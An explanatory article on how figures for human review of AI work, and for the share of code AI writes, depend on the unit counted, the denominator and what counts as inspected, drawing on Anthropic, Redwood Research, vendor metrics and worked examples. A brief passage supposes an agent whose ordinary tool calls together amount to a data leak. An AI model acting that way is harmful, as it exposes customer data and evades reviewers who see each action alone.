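# Counting human review of AI work: units, denominators and what counts as inspected

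## What a review coverage figure measures: one week of AI work counted five ways

Human review of AI work means that a person checks what an artificial intelligence (AI) system has written, decided or done. For example, a programmer might read machine-written code before it enters a product, or a clerk might approve a refund that a customer-service system has proposed. AI systems now produce more work than their users can read in full, so companies, researchers and regulators want to know how much of it people still check. The answer is usually a percentage. A company might state that people review 90% of what its AI produces. The meaning of that figure depends on what the company counts, which work it includes in the total, and what a person must do before an item counts as checked.

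A *unit* is the thing that a statistic counts once, such as a line of code, a document, a payment or a whole task. The *denominator* is the total number of units, the number that one divides by. A unit is *inspected* if it meets a stated condition, and a usable condition names who looked and what they looked at. *Review coverage* is the quotient:

review coverage = units that a person inspected ÷ all units in the denominator

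Software researchers used this measure before AI wrote much code. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, defined it as the proportion of changes to a program that had gone through code review, in which teammates critique a change. They also calculated it as the proportion of changed lines. Coverage measures how much was reviewed, and work with high coverage can still have defects. In one release of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, 87% of the components later found to have defects had full review coverage, compared with 90% of all components. After the researchers allowed for other factors, though, components with less coverage did tend to have more defects.

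What counts as "inspected" can vary widely. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a person may set the goal, approve a plan, confirm a transaction, watch a stream of activity, step in midway, examine the finished product or investigate an incident afterwards. She sees something different at each point. A person who approves a high-level plan, for example, can't catch a wrong value in one of the commands that carry it out. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, want AI companies to record whether a person reviewed each piece of AI-generated research work and what kind of review it was. They warn that one company may use "review" for a quick glance and another for a detailed audit, which would make their figures hard to compare.

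Much of the work that people now try to count comes from *agents*, AI systems that use tools to act, for example by running code or sending messages. Each action through a tool, such as opening a file, searching a database or sending an email, is a *tool call*. A *transcript* is the full record of one run. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, it includes the agent's outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. Each transcript from tests run by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, holds the equivalent of dozens of pages of text, according to its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. Agents that write code usually deliver it as a *pull request*, which GitHub's *About pull requests* describes as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch, a separate line of work on the code, into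 another. Colleagues can discuss the proposal line by line before anyone merges it into the project.

### An invented week

The company and numbers in this example are invented. In one week, the company's AI agents finish 50 tasks, making 10,000 tool calls and opening 200 pull requests that change 40,000 lines of code. One person does all the reviewing. She reads the AI's closing summary of every task and 180 of the pull requests, which change 16,000 lines. She also approves 500 tool calls before they run and reads one transcript from beginning to end.

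| What the company counts | Total | Condition for "inspected" | Inspected | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | she read the AI's closing summary | 50 | 100% |
| Pull requests | 200 | she read the change | 180 | 90% |
| Changed lines | 40,000 | she read the line | 16,000 | 40% |
| Tool calls | 10,000 | she approved the call before it ran | 500 | 5% |
| Tasks | 50 | she read the whole transcript | 1 | 2% |

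All five percentages are correct, and each could follow the words "a person reviewed". They differ for more than one reason.

The figures for pull requests and lines are based on the same reviews. The 180 pull requests she read contain 16,000 changed lines, or about 89 each. The 20 she did not read contain the other 24,000, or 1,200 each. She skipped a tenth of the pull requests but three-fifths of the changed lines.

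The first and last rows have the same unit and denominator, and only the condition changes. Reading a summary takes a minute, while reading a transcript may take an afternoon. People disagree on whether reading a summary counts as review, but it shows the reader different things than a transcript does. Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent that books flights. The transcript may end with the agent saying it has booked the flight, while the outcome, in the guide's terms, is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A person who reads only the closing message has inspected the agent's claim and not the outcome.

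The figure for tool calls also omits any calls she saw only afterward, when she read the one transcript. If that task was of average length, it had 200 calls. She then saw between 500 and 700 calls in the week, depending on how many of the 200 she had already approved. A company that counted calls seen instead of calls approved could report up to 7%.

Survey answers also depend on the unit counted. In 2026 LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey. According to Inc. Russia, 82% of respondents said staff still manually check most or all AI-generated code. A respondent from the invented company could truthfully answer "most" if he was thinking of pull requests, but not if he was thinking of lines.

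### Units of unequal size

The gap between 90% and 40% follows a simple rule. Let the large unit be the pull request and the small unit the line. Then

coverage by small unit = coverage by large unit × (average size of an inspected large unit ÷ average size of all large units)

For the invented week, this is 0.90 × (88.9 ÷ 200) = 0.40. The two figures agree when the pull requests people read are, on average, as long as pull requests in general, so they differ when people read the short ones and leave the long ones.

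A smaller example shows how much these figures can differ. Suppose an agent completes ten tasks. Nine take 10 actions each and the tenth takes 910, for a total of 1,000. If a reviewer inspects the nine short tasks completely and does not open the long one, she covers 90% of the tasks and 9% of the actions. If she inspects only the long task completely, she covers 10% of the tasks and 91% of the actions.

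In the software projects that McIntosh and colleagues studied, it hardly mattered whether review coverage was measured by changes or by lines. Components with a high share of reviewed changes also had a high share of reviewed lines, and the correlation was so strong that the researchers kept only the simpler measure, the share of changes. Their models performed about the same when they used the share of lines instead. But a correlation across components does not establish that the two percentages were equal for any of them. The study also dates from 2014, when people wrote the changes.

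The sizes of changes are now shifting. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*, a Finnish trade-press article whose title means that AI writes code faster than a person can check it, reports figures from LinearB, which sells software for measuring engineering work. The figures cover 2.7 million pull requests by 83,000 developers in 253 organisations. Large changes made with AI assistance were 2.6 times the size of comparable changes made without it, and pull requests from agents waited more than five times as long for review as others did. These are a vendor's data and deserve some caution. But if the changes that wait longest are also the largest, then large changes will be overrepresented among those still unread at the end of any week, as in the invented company.

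### Any part or all parts

A person often looks at only some parts of a large unit, so counting requires a rule for partly inspected units. Under the *any-part rule*, a unit counts as inspected if a person looked at any part of it. Under the *all-parts rule*, it counts only if a person looked at every part.

Suppose that every unit has *k* parts and that a person inspects each part with probability *p*, independently of the others. A given part escapes her with probability 1 − p, so all k parts escape her with probability (1 − p)^k. The any-part rule counts every unit except those, which gives a coverage of

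1 − (1 − p)^k

She sees all k parts with probability p × p × … × p, so the all-parts rule gives

p^k

Take tasks of 20 actions. If she looks at one action in ten, the any-part rule gives 1 − 0.9^20, or 88% of tasks. If she looks at nine actions in ten, the all-parts rule gives 0.9^20, or 12% of tasks. The person who saw very little gets the high figure, and the person who saw nearly everything gets the low one. The effect grows with the number of parts:

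| Parts per unit (k) | Any-part rule, person sees 10% of parts | All-parts rule, person sees 90% of parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 5 | 41% | 59% |
| 10 | 65% | 35% |
| 20 | 88% | 12% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 0.5% |

People who test AI agents know the same algebra. Anthropic's guide distinguishes pass@k, the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts, from pass^k, the chance that it succeeds every time. An agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, and about a 42% chance of succeeding in all three. Having separate names helps keep these figures from being confused, but the two ways of counting a partly inspected task seldom have names outside technical writing.

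*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems in 26 fields, of which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. If such a run is the unit, k is ten or less for most of these systems, and the table's third row is their worst case. Tasks in the invented week are far longer, averaging 200 calls. If the reviewer's 500 approvals had fallen at random among the 10,000 calls, p would be 0.05, and the chance that a 200-call task contained no approved call would be 0.95^200, or about 1 in 29,000. The company could then say that a person had inspected part of every task. Under the all-parts rule, her approvals would not complete any task, and only the transcript she read would count.

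Assuming independence simplifies the calculation, but real reviews are often clustered. A person who opens a task tends to look at several of its actions, and agent software may ask for approval of some kinds of call and never of others. Without the assumption, and with units of equal length, any-part coverage can be anywhere from p to k × p (or 100%, if that is smaller). All-parts coverage can be anywhere from 1 − k(1 − p) (or zero, if that is negative) to p. If a person sees 10% of the actions in a set of 20-action tasks, any-part coverage can therefore be anywhere from 10% to 100%. Reading one task in ten from start to finish gives 10% under both rules. Looking at the same number of actions, but two in every task, gives 100% under the any-part rule and zero under the all-parts rule.

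### What goes into the total

The choice of denominator can change a coverage figure as much as the definition of "inspected" does. The invented company counted every pull request its agents opened. If it abandoned the 20 unread ones and counted only what it merged, its coverage would be 100%, whether measured by pull requests (180 of 180) or by lines (16,000 of 16,000). Either denominator is defensible, because unmerged code cannot break the product, but the 24,000 abandoned lines are still work the agents did.

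Some units drop out because no record connects them to a review. McIntosh and colleagues began with five software systems and could compute coverage for three. They could link only 2% of changes to reviews for the Android operating system and 14% for the office suite LibreOffice, so they removed both. Such low shares may mean that few changes were reviewed or that the records failed to match. If the researchers had divided by the linked changes alone, both systems would have had 100% coverage.

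Output also grows at different rates depending on the unit counted. *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, a report by the Ukrainian outlet UA.News that draws on the technology site Ars Technica, describes a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University of 300 million work events from more than 700 software companies. After the companies adopted AI agents, lines of code rose by 30% on average, merge requests (another name for pull requests) by 23%, and commits, the saved steps that make up a merge request, by 20%. The rate at which teams closed tasks in their tracking systems showed no statistically significant change.

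Suppose a company inspected everything before it adopted agents, then grew at exactly these rates while its staff kept inspecting the same quantity as before. It would now cover 77% of its lines, 81% of its merge requests and 83% of its commits, but still 100% of its closed tasks.

### What each unit is good for

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Everything a model produces can be counted in tokens, including emails, programs and the model's own intermediate reasoning, so a token total covers all of its output. Providers also bill by the token, so the count already exists. Firms use it mainly to track cost. ETN reports that the heaviest token users in LinearB's data cost 35.20 dollars per coding day, almost 75% more than three months earlier. In the LeadDev survey, according to Inc. Russia, 30% of respondents tracked token use, while 22%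 tracked defects found after release. The token doesn't work as a unit of review because nobody can judge one by itself. The share of tokens reviewed would also fall whenever a new model reasoned at greater length before giving the same answer.

A *line* of code is small enough for a reviewer to comment on and large enough to mean something, and counting lines gives longer changes more weight. Line counts can also be used to compare review with output over time. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that in leading open-source AI projects people were writing fewer review comments per line of code while the volume of code rose. But every line counts the same, so three thousand lines that a developer moved from one folder to another count for more than the one line that switches off a password check. The total also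 depends on which lines are counted. McIntosh and colleagues added removed lines to new ones, so a reworded line, which standard tools record as one removal and one addition, counts twice.

The pull request is the easiest unit to count for code because teams already work in pull requests, and each one has an author, a date and a recorded approval. But the author decides how big it is. GitHub lets developers break a large change into a chain of smaller "stacked" pull requests that colleagues can review one by one. If the invented company's agents had split each of the 20 long, unread pull requests into six, the total would have been 300, and the same reading would have covered 60% of them instead of 90%. Sizes also change over time. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports from the LeadDev survey that pull requests are getting bigger, and that half of respondents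 saw the number per developer rise by at least 25% after they adopted AI tools.

Outside software, the nearest equivalent is the *document*: a memo, a contract, an analysis of experimental data. People receive and sign documents, so counting them matches how responsibility works in an office. But the count ignores length, and it is easy to apply the any-part rule without meaning to, because someone who has read the first page of a 60-page report will usually say she has read the report. A document also doesn't show what an agent did while producing it, such as deleting a file. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the stronger claim that reviewers cannot reliably catch agents' errors from outputs alone, and argues for supervising agents while they run.

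Counting *decisions* emphasises consequences. If a bank makes 1,000 loan decisions with AI help, its customers would understand that total. But someone must first define what counts as a decision and how much AI involvement is needed to include it. Chan and colleagues propose surveying AI companies' staff about high-stakes decisions, such as launching a large training run. Their draft questions cover many forms of AI involvement, including generating the options, supplying the analysis, drafting the memo, and making a recommendation that people adopted with little change. The researchers rate the survey's feasibility as low to moderate, partly because each company would have to define which decisions to track.

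A *transaction* is an event with an outside party that leaves an entry in a ledger, such as a payment, an order or a refund. The entry makes a transaction hard to leave out of the total. In a made-up test in Anthropic's guide, an agent must verify a customer's identity, process a refund of at most 100 dollars and send a confirmation. This is one task and one transaction, but it takes at least three tool calls. A reviewer who checks only the refund entry has covered 100% of transactions but at most a third of the calls, and has not seen whether the agent verified the customer. A plain count of transactions also gives a five-dollar refund the same weight as a five-thousand-dollar one.

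The *action*, or tool call, is the unit closest to what an agent does to the world, and counting it doesn't require knowing how a customer has built the agent. For that reason, Anthropic analysed single tool calls when it studied agents across thousands of customers of its programming interface. This meant it saw each action in isolation and could not reconstruct the sequence, which matters to a reviewer. Opening a customer list, compressing a file and sending an attachment are each ordinary acts, but together they may be a leak. Actions also differ greatly in importance, since an agent may read a hundred files for every one it changes. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies list which actions their AI systems may take under which level of human approval, and such a list would allow a separate count of the actions that matter.

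Two units between the action and the task come from the way people use agents. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by Jellyfish Research, part of a firm that sells engineering analytics, treats a *turn* as the agent's activity between one human input and the next, and groups turns into *sessions* because productivity measures fit sessions better. Software logs sessions automatically, which makes large samples possible. Anthropic examined about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people who used its coding agent. But a session ends when the person stops, and one piece of work may spread over several sessions or share a session with others.

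The *task* is what somebody asked for, so it is the natural unit for the person who asked. Counting tasks hides their size, as the task of 910 actions showed, and makes the any-part rule tempting because tasks have so many parts. Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors examine a larger unit, the *contribution*, by which they mean a meaningful piece of research and development work for which a person or team is accountable, such as the integration of a new dataset. Purpose and effect define a contribution, whatever its size, and one may consist of many pull requests or hundreds of agent runs at once. Contributions are hard to split for convenience, since whoever directed the work answers for the whole. Counting them also gives very small denominators, so if the invented company's 50 tasks served five contributions, each unexamined contribution would lower the week's coverage by 20 percentage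 points.

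## The share of code written by AI: what company claims divide by what

A company must know how much AI-written code it has before it can say how much of that code people review. Companies usually give the amount as a share of all their code, normally counted in lines. Like review coverage, this share depends on the denominator, and it also depends on the rule for when a line counts as the AI's. Anthropic is a useful example because it has given two figures and explained the difference between them, and because outsiders disputed an earlier claim.

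### The 90% claim of 2025

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He did not specify whose code he meant or how to count it. In September he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. He then told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, in an interview that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true on many teams, but not uniformly. Several news articles reported the stronger statement without this qualification.

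The AI share reported for many teams can be far from the share for the whole company, because each team's share is a fraction of that team's code alone. Suppose a company has ten teams that produce equal amounts of code. If AI writes 90% of the code on three teams and 30% on the other seven, it writes 48% of the company's code.

About seven months after the prediction, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research disputed the claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* The post estimated that AI wrote around 90% of merged lines on a minority of Anthropic's teams and something more like 50% across the company. It counted a line as merged if the line had entered a codebase that other employees might use or that the company might deploy. The estimate is an informed guess rather than a count, based on public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic staff.

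The author also gave a higher estimate for a wider denominator. Programmers write many scripts that they run once and never merge, for instance to convert a data file or plot a result. If the total included all code that was at all useful, he thought the AI share would probably be closer to 90% than to 50%, though this was hard to measure. He did not think most people had that total in mind when they heard Amodei's claim. To judge the prediction, he proposed counting the sort of code that employees write or might have written, as measured by what they commit to the relevant repositories. This excludes code that models produce as practice during their training. Code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, such as an extra web page for viewing experimental results, still counts if it is the kind of thing employees do write.

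Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish the number in a formal document, such as the system card that accompanies a new model, and to explain what it included.

### What Anthropic's 80% counts

Anthropic later published a measured figure in an essay, *When AI builds itself*, rather than in a system card. According to the essay, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, its coding agent, in February 2025. A footnote defines the figure as the share of lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. It adds that Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

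Like Redwood's two estimates, these two figures differ in what the total includes. They do not settle the dispute about 2025, because the share could have risen from about half to more than 80% in the seven months between them.

Anthropic calls its lower figure conservative for two reasons. The software that traces lines back to Claude misses some of them, which lowers the numerator. The lines not attributed to Claude also include auto-generated code and other material that no person wrote by hand. A build tool might produce thousands of such lines from a template. These lines enlarge the denominator, so subtracting 80% from 100% overstates the share written by people.

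Another number in the essay makes this explanation plausible. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the remaining 20% would still be 1.6 times everything the engineer merged in 2024. Anthropic describes these engineers as directing and reviewing instead of typing, so they seem unlikely to be writing more by hand than before. The calculation is rough, because "more than 80%" could mean 85% or 88%, and at 87.5% the remainder would equal the engineer's entire 2024 output. Even then, some of the remainder is probably code that no person typed. Errors can also go the other way if a person rewrites a line that the pipeline still credits to Claude, so the reported share depends on the rules for assigning a line to an author.

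The Decoder put more than 90% in its headline about the essay, while The Next Web used the measured figure in its headline, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

### One codebase, several shares

A hypothetical company shows how much the choice of denominator changes the result. It merges 100,000 lines of code in a month. Its records attribute 80,000 of them to AI, a build tool generated 10,000 lines of boilerplate, and people typed the other 10,000. Its staff also ran 100,000 lines of one-off scripts that month, and AI wrote 99% of those.

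| What the company includes | AI-written lines | All lines | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged lines | 80,000 | 100,000 | 80% |
| Merged lines without boilerplate | 80,000 | 90,000 | 89% |
| Merged lines and scripts | 179,000 | 200,000 | 89.5% |
| Merged lines and scripts, without boilerplate | 179,000 | 190,000 | 94% |

The scripts raise the share because the combined figure is an average of two shares, weighted by the number of lines in each group. Let AI write a share *b* of merged lines and a share *a* of script lines, where *a* is the higher. To bring the combined share up to a target *t* between them, the company needs

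script lines per merged line = (t − b) ÷ (a − t)

For the invented company to reach 90%, the formula gives (0.90 − 0.80) ÷ (0.99 − 0.90), or about 1.1 lines of script for each merged line. The formula can also be applied to the 2025 dispute. If AI wrote half of Anthropic's merged lines and 99% of its scripts, the combined share would pass 70%, the midpoint between 50% and 90%, once staff produced 0.7 lines of script per merged line. It would reach 90% at 4.4 lines. The wider figure could therefore be closer to 90% than to 50%, as Redwood stated, with only a modest amount of throwaway code, but a figure of 90% or more would have required a great deal of it.

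Some makers of programming tools publish their formulas, which have important differences. JetBrains divides committed AI-generated lines by the sum of AI-generated and human-authored committed lines. Boilerplate from a build tool is neither AI-generated nor human-authored. The invented company's share would be 89% if the software recognised this, and 80% if it counted the boilerplate as human work.

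GitKraken's *AI-Assisted Percentage* classifies whole pull requests or commits. A change counts as AI-assisted if its record credits an AI as co-author, or if the developer used an AI tool within a set time of the change (60 minutes by default). Every changed line in it goes into the numerator, which is the any-part rule applied to authorship. If pull requests counted as AI-assisted contain 96,000 of the invented company's 100,000 merged lines, the share is 96%, although AI wrote 80,000.

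Span, which sells software for measuring engineering work, lets customers choose which pull requests count in the denominator. According to Span's *How are PRs considered "qualified" in AI Impact metrics?*, the default view covers merged pull requests that contain code its detector can analyse. Customers can switch on the rest, which Span says gives a conservative estimate across all engineering work. Two managers using Span on the same code could therefore report different shares without either making a mistake.

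Shares of public code use another denominator. The Next Web reports that Claude Code accounts for 4.5% of public commits on GitHub, or 2.6 million a week. Anthropic puts total GitHub commits at 275 million a week by mid-2026, and 2.6 million is about 1% of that. Anthropic's total may include private projects, and the two counts may date from different months.

### Shares above 100%

Some published ratios exceed 100% because the numerator includes items that the denominator leaves out, so they are not true shares. Span's *Understanding Accepted AI Lines vs. All Merged Lines* describes one such ratio, which divides the AI-generated lines that developers accepted by all the lines the organisation merged in the same period. A line counts as accepted when a developer keeps an AI tool's suggestion while working on any branch, but it enters the denominator only if somebody later merges it.

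Before accepted code is merged, developers may remove it or reviewers may ask for changes, and some branches are never merged. Deleted lines also count as accepted. Suppose a developer accepts a 200-line function, then accepts a replacement that deletes those 200 lines and adds 200 others. She has accepted 600 lines, but merging the final version adds only 200 to the product, so the ratio of accepted to merged lines is 300%.

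In Span's worked example, developers accept 9,000 lines from Cursor, an AI code editor, and 3,000 from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, while the organisation merges 10,000 lines. The ratio is 12,000 ÷ 10,000, or 120%. If a manager selects only Copilot, the ratio falls to 30%, because the numerator drops to 3,000 while the denominator still includes all 10,000 merged lines. Span assumes that each accepted Cursor autocompletion is two lines, whatever its length, so Cursor's figures run higher than those of tools that report their lines directly.

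Span warns that the ratio compares volumes of code and does not show who wrote it. No record links a particular accepted line to a particular merged one. To measure authorship, Span offers a separate AI code ratio, which scores the merged code itself and usually comes out lower. Span's earlier help page, *What is the definition of Accepted AI lines*, called a ratio above 100% a positive sign of AI adoption. That is reasonable as a measure of how much people use the tools, but for a company that wants to know what its product contains, a high ratio mostly reflects accepted code that was not merged.

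The meaning of "accepted" varies between products. LinearB's *Total Lines Accepted Metric* uses it for lines that developers merged into the main branch, which is Span's denominator. A manager who switched from one product to the other could see the "accepted" total fall sharply even if the developers' work hadn't changed.

Cursor's own statistics have also confused users. In the forum thread *What do Agent AI Stats (Today) and Tab AI Stats actually measure?*, a user asked how a percentage could reach 217%. According to the reply, the tool divides the lines a person accepted or kept by the lines the AI suggested that day. One possible cause is that people accept lines the AI suggested on an earlier day. Another thread, *totalLinesAdded < nonAiLinesAdded*, concerns a change for which Cursor reported more human-written lines than total lines. Cursor leaves blank lines out of the total to make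 the AI percentage more meaningful, but can include some of them in the count of human lines. Dividing the human count by the total for that change would give a human share above 100%.

### From lines to work

Even a well-defined share of lines leaves out work that produces few lines or none. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, people spent 17% of sessions operating software, 14% planning or exploring, and 13% producing analysis or prose. Debugging can also take hours and end in a change that adds almost nothing to a line count. In one case Anthropic describes, an upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to one obscure debugging setting in about two hours, which would normally have taken two to three days.

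The share also doesn't convert directly into productivity. If people went on writing as many lines by hand as before, a 90% AI share would mean ten times the output. Redwood Research's author guessed that the true gain in engineers' productivity at such a share was less than twofold, because AI lets people produce low-value code with little effort, which raises the share but adds little. A reader disagreed, arguing that developers at good organisations answer for what they merge, and said he would have been surprised by a gain below fourfold. Anthropic says that its eightfold rise in lines almost certainly overstates the gain. In March 2026 it polled 130 employees on its research teams, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. The company believes the real figure was somewhat lower.

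Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, measures work instead of lines of code. It estimates how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. The estimate, called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the scale. At level 0 AI has no part in the work. At level 3 it "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Level 5 is full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that a system at level 5 would find a problem, work out a solution, build and test it, and deploy it without human involvement.

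Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, but had not reached level 5 in any area Anthropic measured. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, including the 26% that Claude led, so more than 64% was at level 3, where a person still directs the work closely.

A line share and an index of this kind can differ widely for the same task. If an engineer dictates each step and Claude types all the code, Claude has written 100% of the lines, but the task is at level 3 and doesn't count toward the 26%. If Claude investigates a fault alone and reports that no change is needed, it has led the task but written no lines.

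*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* ("Anthropic: Claude already leads 26% of internal AI R&D work"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports how Anthropic built the index. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records of July 2026, including Slack messages, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model judged the automation level.

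A percentage of "work" depends on how the categories are weighted. If the 378 finest categories counted equally, 26% would be about 98 of them. If each counted by the hours staff used to spend on it, a few large categories could make up most of the total. The percentage also depends on the records, since a judge working from messages and documents may miss a decision that two researchers made in conversation and so credit Claude with more of the task than it did.

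The larger concern is that Anthropic's models rated Anthropic's models. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges this risk and the lack of a standard method. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic had a Claude judge decide whether a model or a researcher had proposed the better next step in a research session. At moments when the researcher had taken a detour, the judge preferred the proposal from Anthropic's best model 64% of the time. Anthropic then repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's step had been a strong one, and the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. This is evidence that the judge does not always side with AI, at least on that task, but it is little evidence of whether a judge can tell "collaborates" from "leads" in a month of chat messages.

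Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check measurements like these. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has already published one outside study of the company's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the investigation. METR found that human researchers remained in control and that much of the acceleration came from their use of AI as a research assistant. This fits an index in which level 3 is by far the largest group, but METR was studying how fast the company's progress had become, not the share of work that AI leads. Outsiders also cannot fully retrace METR's reasoning because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

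### How authorship shares bear on review

Level 4 on Epoch's scale has a person supervising, but it does not specify how much of the code that person reads. Anthropic says that its engineers review the code Claude writes, that human review has become a bottleneck as output grows, and that an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. It does not state what share of merged lines a person has read. At a company where AI writes 80% of the code, people could review all of that code or none of it.

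An authorship share can still help a reader interpret a review figure. Suppose that AI wrote a share *s* of merged lines and that people reviewed a share *c* of the same lines. The coverage of the AI-written part is then at least

(c + s − 1) ÷ s

or zero, if that is negative. It is at most c ÷ s, or 100% if that is smaller. The lower limit describes a company whose reviewers read every line that AI did not write before turning to the rest. With s = 80% and c = 90%, people must have reviewed at least 87.5% of the AI's lines. With c = 50%, they reviewed between 37.5% and 62.5%. When the AI share is small the limits can be useless. If AI wrote 20% of the code and people reviewed 80% of it, they may have read all the AI's lines or none.

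The calculation works only if both percentages have the same denominator. The invented company could announce that AI writes about 90% of its code, counting scripts, and that people review 90% of its code, counting only what it merges. If nobody read the 100,000 lines of scripts, people read 90,000 of the 200,000 lines. They read between 70,000 and 80,000 of the 179,000 lines that AI wrote, or 39% to 45%.

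## Recording who wrote what when people and AI work together

The limits calculated above assume that every line belongs either to an AI or to a person, but many lines belong to both. In October 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of the Linux operating system, was working on a faster way for Linux to read files. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that he directed Claude Code's work on the code, the test programs, the review and the first draft of the description. He also told other developers that each of his sessions with such a tool ends with a long cleanup pass. A record of this work could name Claude, Torvalds or both.

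### Five ways to assign mixed work

*Attribution* is the record or estimate of whether a person or an AI wrote a piece of work. Attributing mixed work requires a rule, and people use at least five. The *first draft* rule credits the work to whoever produced the first version. The *last edit* rule credits it to whoever changed it most recently. The *majority* rule credits the whole unit to whoever wrote more than half of it. The *any assistance* rule, which GitKraken applies to pull requests, counts a unit as AI work if an AI had any part in it. Under *self-report*, developers are asked who wrote the work, and each answers by their own standard.

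In one case, an AI drafts a 100-line file and a person rewrites 10 of the lines. In another, a person writes all 100 lines and an AI tool changes the spacing on every line.

| Rule | AI drafts 100 lines, person rewrites 10 | Person writes 100 lines, AI reformats all |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 100% AI | 0% AI |
| Last edit, line by line | 90% | 100% |
| Last edit, whole file | 0% | 100% |
| Majority of the lines | 100% | 0% or 100% |
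| Any assistance | 100% | 100% |
| Self-report | probably 90% to 100% | probably 0% |

In both cases the AI's share can be anything from nothing to everything. The majority rule gives two answers for the reformatted file because it needs another rule for assigning each line to an author. The file is hers if lines belong to whoever composed them, but the AI's if they belong to whoever touched them last.

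The first-draft rule suits a manager who wants to know how much typing AI has replaced. The any-assistance rule suits an investigator who wants to know where an AI could have introduced a fault. Even reformatting can introduce one, because in the programming language Python, spacing is part of a program's meaning.

Linux developers discussed the reformatting case when Gilbert (2025), in *[RFC PATCH] docs*, proposed that contributors disclose automatically generated code. Konstantin Ryabitsev replied that Linux accepts such material all the time, including auto-formatted code, and had not required contributors to mention it. *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* now exempts tools that make trivial changes to existing content, so the reformatted file would probably need no label. GitKraken would count it as AI-assisted if the developer ran the tool within an hour of the change.

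### Recording authorship automatically

JetBrains collects the data for the formula described earlier from its own code editors and their AI plug-ins. Old versions do not send this data, so if a developer has updated the editor but not Junie, JetBrains' coding agent, the statistics leave out Junie's work. The statistics also cover only a fixed set of tools, so code that a developer copies from a chatbot in a web browser may count as human-written.

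JetBrains publishes a second figure, the share of AI-generated lines that users accepted, which a manager could mistake for a measure of review. When an agent finishes a task, every line it added or deleted counts as accepted, even if the user never opens the file, unless the user discards it or rolls it back with one of several buttons. JetBrains does not list deleting the code by hand as a rollback. Jonathan Barazany, who is responsible for AI at Nayax, argues in barazany.dev's *How We Measured 65% AI-Written Code (And Why Lines Don't Matter)* (2026) that "accepted" stopped meaning anything once agents wrote for long stretches alone, rather than offering suggestions that a programmer judged one at a time.

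An *agent trace* is a record, made while an agent works, of which lines it changed and in which conversation. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft standard for such records. Each record lists files and ranges of lines, and can link to the conversation and name the model. It can also label the author of each range as human, AI, mixed or unknown. "Mixed" covers AI output that a person edited and human code that an AI edited. In the first case above, the 10 rewritten lines would be mixed, or human if she deleted the AI's lines and typed new ones. In the second case, all 100 lines would be mixed. Anyone who wants a single percentage must still decide how to count mixed lines, and that choice can change the second file's percentage from 0% to 100%.

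Traces are also hard to keep attached to the code. The line numbers in a trace are correct only for the version of the file in which the agent made the change. To find out who wrote a line today, a user looks up the last revision that touched it, with a command such as *git blame*, and then the trace for that revision. Because this lookup follows the last edit rule, it stops at the formatter's revision if somebody later runs a formatter, which leaves no trace, and the AI's part is no longer shown. Cursor provides an optional fingerprint of the text so that tools can follow code that moves, but reformatting would normally change the fingerprint too. The draft leaves open what should happen when developers rebase or merge, which rewrites or combines the history of the code. The smallest valid record does not name a revision, so its line numbers are not tied to any version of the file. The format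 also has no field for whether a person has read the lines.

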